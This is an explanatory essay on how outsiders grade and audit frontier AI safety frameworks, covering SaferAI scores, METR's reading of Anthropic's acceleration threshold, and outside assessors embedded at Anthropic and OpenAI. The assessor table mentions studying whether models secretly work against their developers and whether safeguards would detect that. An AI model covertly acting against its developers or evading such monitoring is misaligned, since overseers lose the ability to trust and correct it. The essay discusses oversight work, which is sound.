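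A log of changes helps outsiders tell a reasonable update from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. That doesn't establish why xAI removed them, but with a log it would have had to give a reason. Keeping a log takes little effort, although it also gives critics a list of every commitment the company has weakened.

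Naming a decision-maker keeps a dispute from going unresolved, but that person or committee also needs the power to delay a release. OpenAI's board has a safety committee with that power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. The campaign also notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee made the requests, so outsiders can't tell whether either one concerned the meaning of a threshold.

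### How outsiders grade frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. It includes 21 indicators of what graders should look for. Under transparency, for example, a framework should be complete enough for outsiders to carry it out. It should also be precise, concise and free of jargon. The redraft above is more precise than the original but several times longer.

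Alaga and colleagues doubted that graders would be consistent. Concepts such as robustness are hard to measure, few people have the expertise to judge them, and the middle grades are difficult to tell apart. They suggested surveying experts, ideally more than 20, and reporting how much the grades varied, because the variation could reveal ambiguities in a framework. They also suggested having experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. The experts might then follow the most prominent among them, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that the text was clear.

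Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, whose framework was then at version 2.2. OpenAI scored 33 per cent. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

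| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

No company had a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk, and none stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10 per cent for measurable safeguard standards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The scores reflect what companies wrote, so a company that protects its models well but writes little about it would score badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

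Neither project measured agreement between graders. Alaga and colleagues graded only hypothetical frameworks, as an illustration. In the project with 65 criteria, one researcher scored three areas and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The team published its reasoning, so readers can challenge a score, but they can't tell how often independent graders would have reached it.

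A developer could measure agreement on a single threshold quite cheaply. Suppose two people classify the same 100 hypothetical models, each puts 70 of them over the threshold, and they give the same answer for 80. If they had distributed those answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

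Perfect agreement would score 1. The developer could repeat the exercise with a redraft and two new readers to find out whether the changes had helped.

### What a compliance review can do with an unclear clause

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, whatever the quality of the framework. Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 that independent third parties carry out such reviews. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42 promised annual external audits of compliance. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised reviews roughly once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer can check that the company wrote a required report and that the right person approved it, but can't judge whether a model's help was "significant", the question readers are most likely to disagree about.

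A reviewer with a wider brief will sometimes find a clause with two reasonable readings. Asking the company what the clause means lets the company set the standard for its own review, but if the reviewer chooses a reading itself, it may hold the company to something the company never promised. Reporting the result under each reading is probably most useful. For example, a reviewer might find that a company complied if "large-scale" deployment means use by every team, but not if it includes a test by thirty engineers. The reviewer could then say which reading it finds more natural and ask for an amendment by a fixed date.

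Reviewers already separate a company's conclusion from its evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but found that Anthropic's report didn't support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR based its own view partly on other tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

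### An outside reading of Anthropic's acceleration threshold

METR's findings in November 2026 tested a threshold that Anthropic had clarified in April. Anthropic had decided that "two years of progress in one" referred to the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not to researchers' productivity. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

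If the threshold had still allowed the productivity reading, some people would have compared 12 with 2 and others 1.9 with 2. The clarification removed the larger disagreement, but 1.9 is so close to the threshold that people can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. They can also disagree about how much of the speedup AI itself has to cause. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, though very uncertainly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If only that part counts, the rate is about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

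Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed", in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic did not adopt that reading. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

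### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Separately from that investigation, both companies agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside assessors work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that this is the highest of three levels. Assessors at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

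In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
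| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, test records and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
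| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and researchers, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI doesn't define | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff OpenAI hasn't approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose that. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI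 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

Neither arrangement lets an outsider settle what a threshold means. METR's brief at Anthropic covers safety practices, so METR could publish its reading of a disputed clause without permission, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide which reading the company followed. METR can only publish its views. Anthropic compares it to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners represent an authority that can give orders.

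OpenAI's assessors have less opportunity even to report on a threshold. Mowshowitz points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest to doing so, since it and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that includes how test results inform release decisions.

To give outsiders more influence, a developer could promise to follow an outside reviewer's reading of a release threshold unless its board publicly rejected that reading and gave reasons. The developer would still make the final decision, but would find it harder to choose a convenient reading unnoticed. It would also have a stronger motive to pick a friendly reviewer.

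### Dependence on the company

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and a company that disliked a report could refuse further access.

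So far this hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. Weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR reported that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating. A harder test will come when a finding could stop a valuable release.

OpenAI's assessors have extra reasons for caution. Three OpenAI safety employees who had worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately, and Mowshowitz thinks this could discourage others from cooperating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the assessment teams' members and the staff they interview.

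A developer could reduce this dependence by using its framework to guarantee access for a fixed period. Withdrawing access early would then be a breach or a change the developer had to log. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks zero on whether they commit to not interfering with outside findings. Anthropic's terms for METR now include much of that commitment. The law offers less help because, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

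Small teams also have limited time. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security executive Jacob Krell argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. Such constraints seriously limit the search for hidden incidents but matter less for interpreting a clause, since six people can read a framework carefully in a few days.

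### What the public can check

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from its November report, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. That danger is real, and publishing everything could add to the risk METR was investigating.

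Some of the new terms help readers judge how much is missing. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. A second reviewer with the same access could also check the first reviewer's work without making the evidence public.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle when the dispute is about wording. The framework is public, so a reviewer can explain in full how it reads a clause and why, even if it has to withhold the test results. Readers can then check the interpretation against the text and need to trust the reviewer only about the facts.
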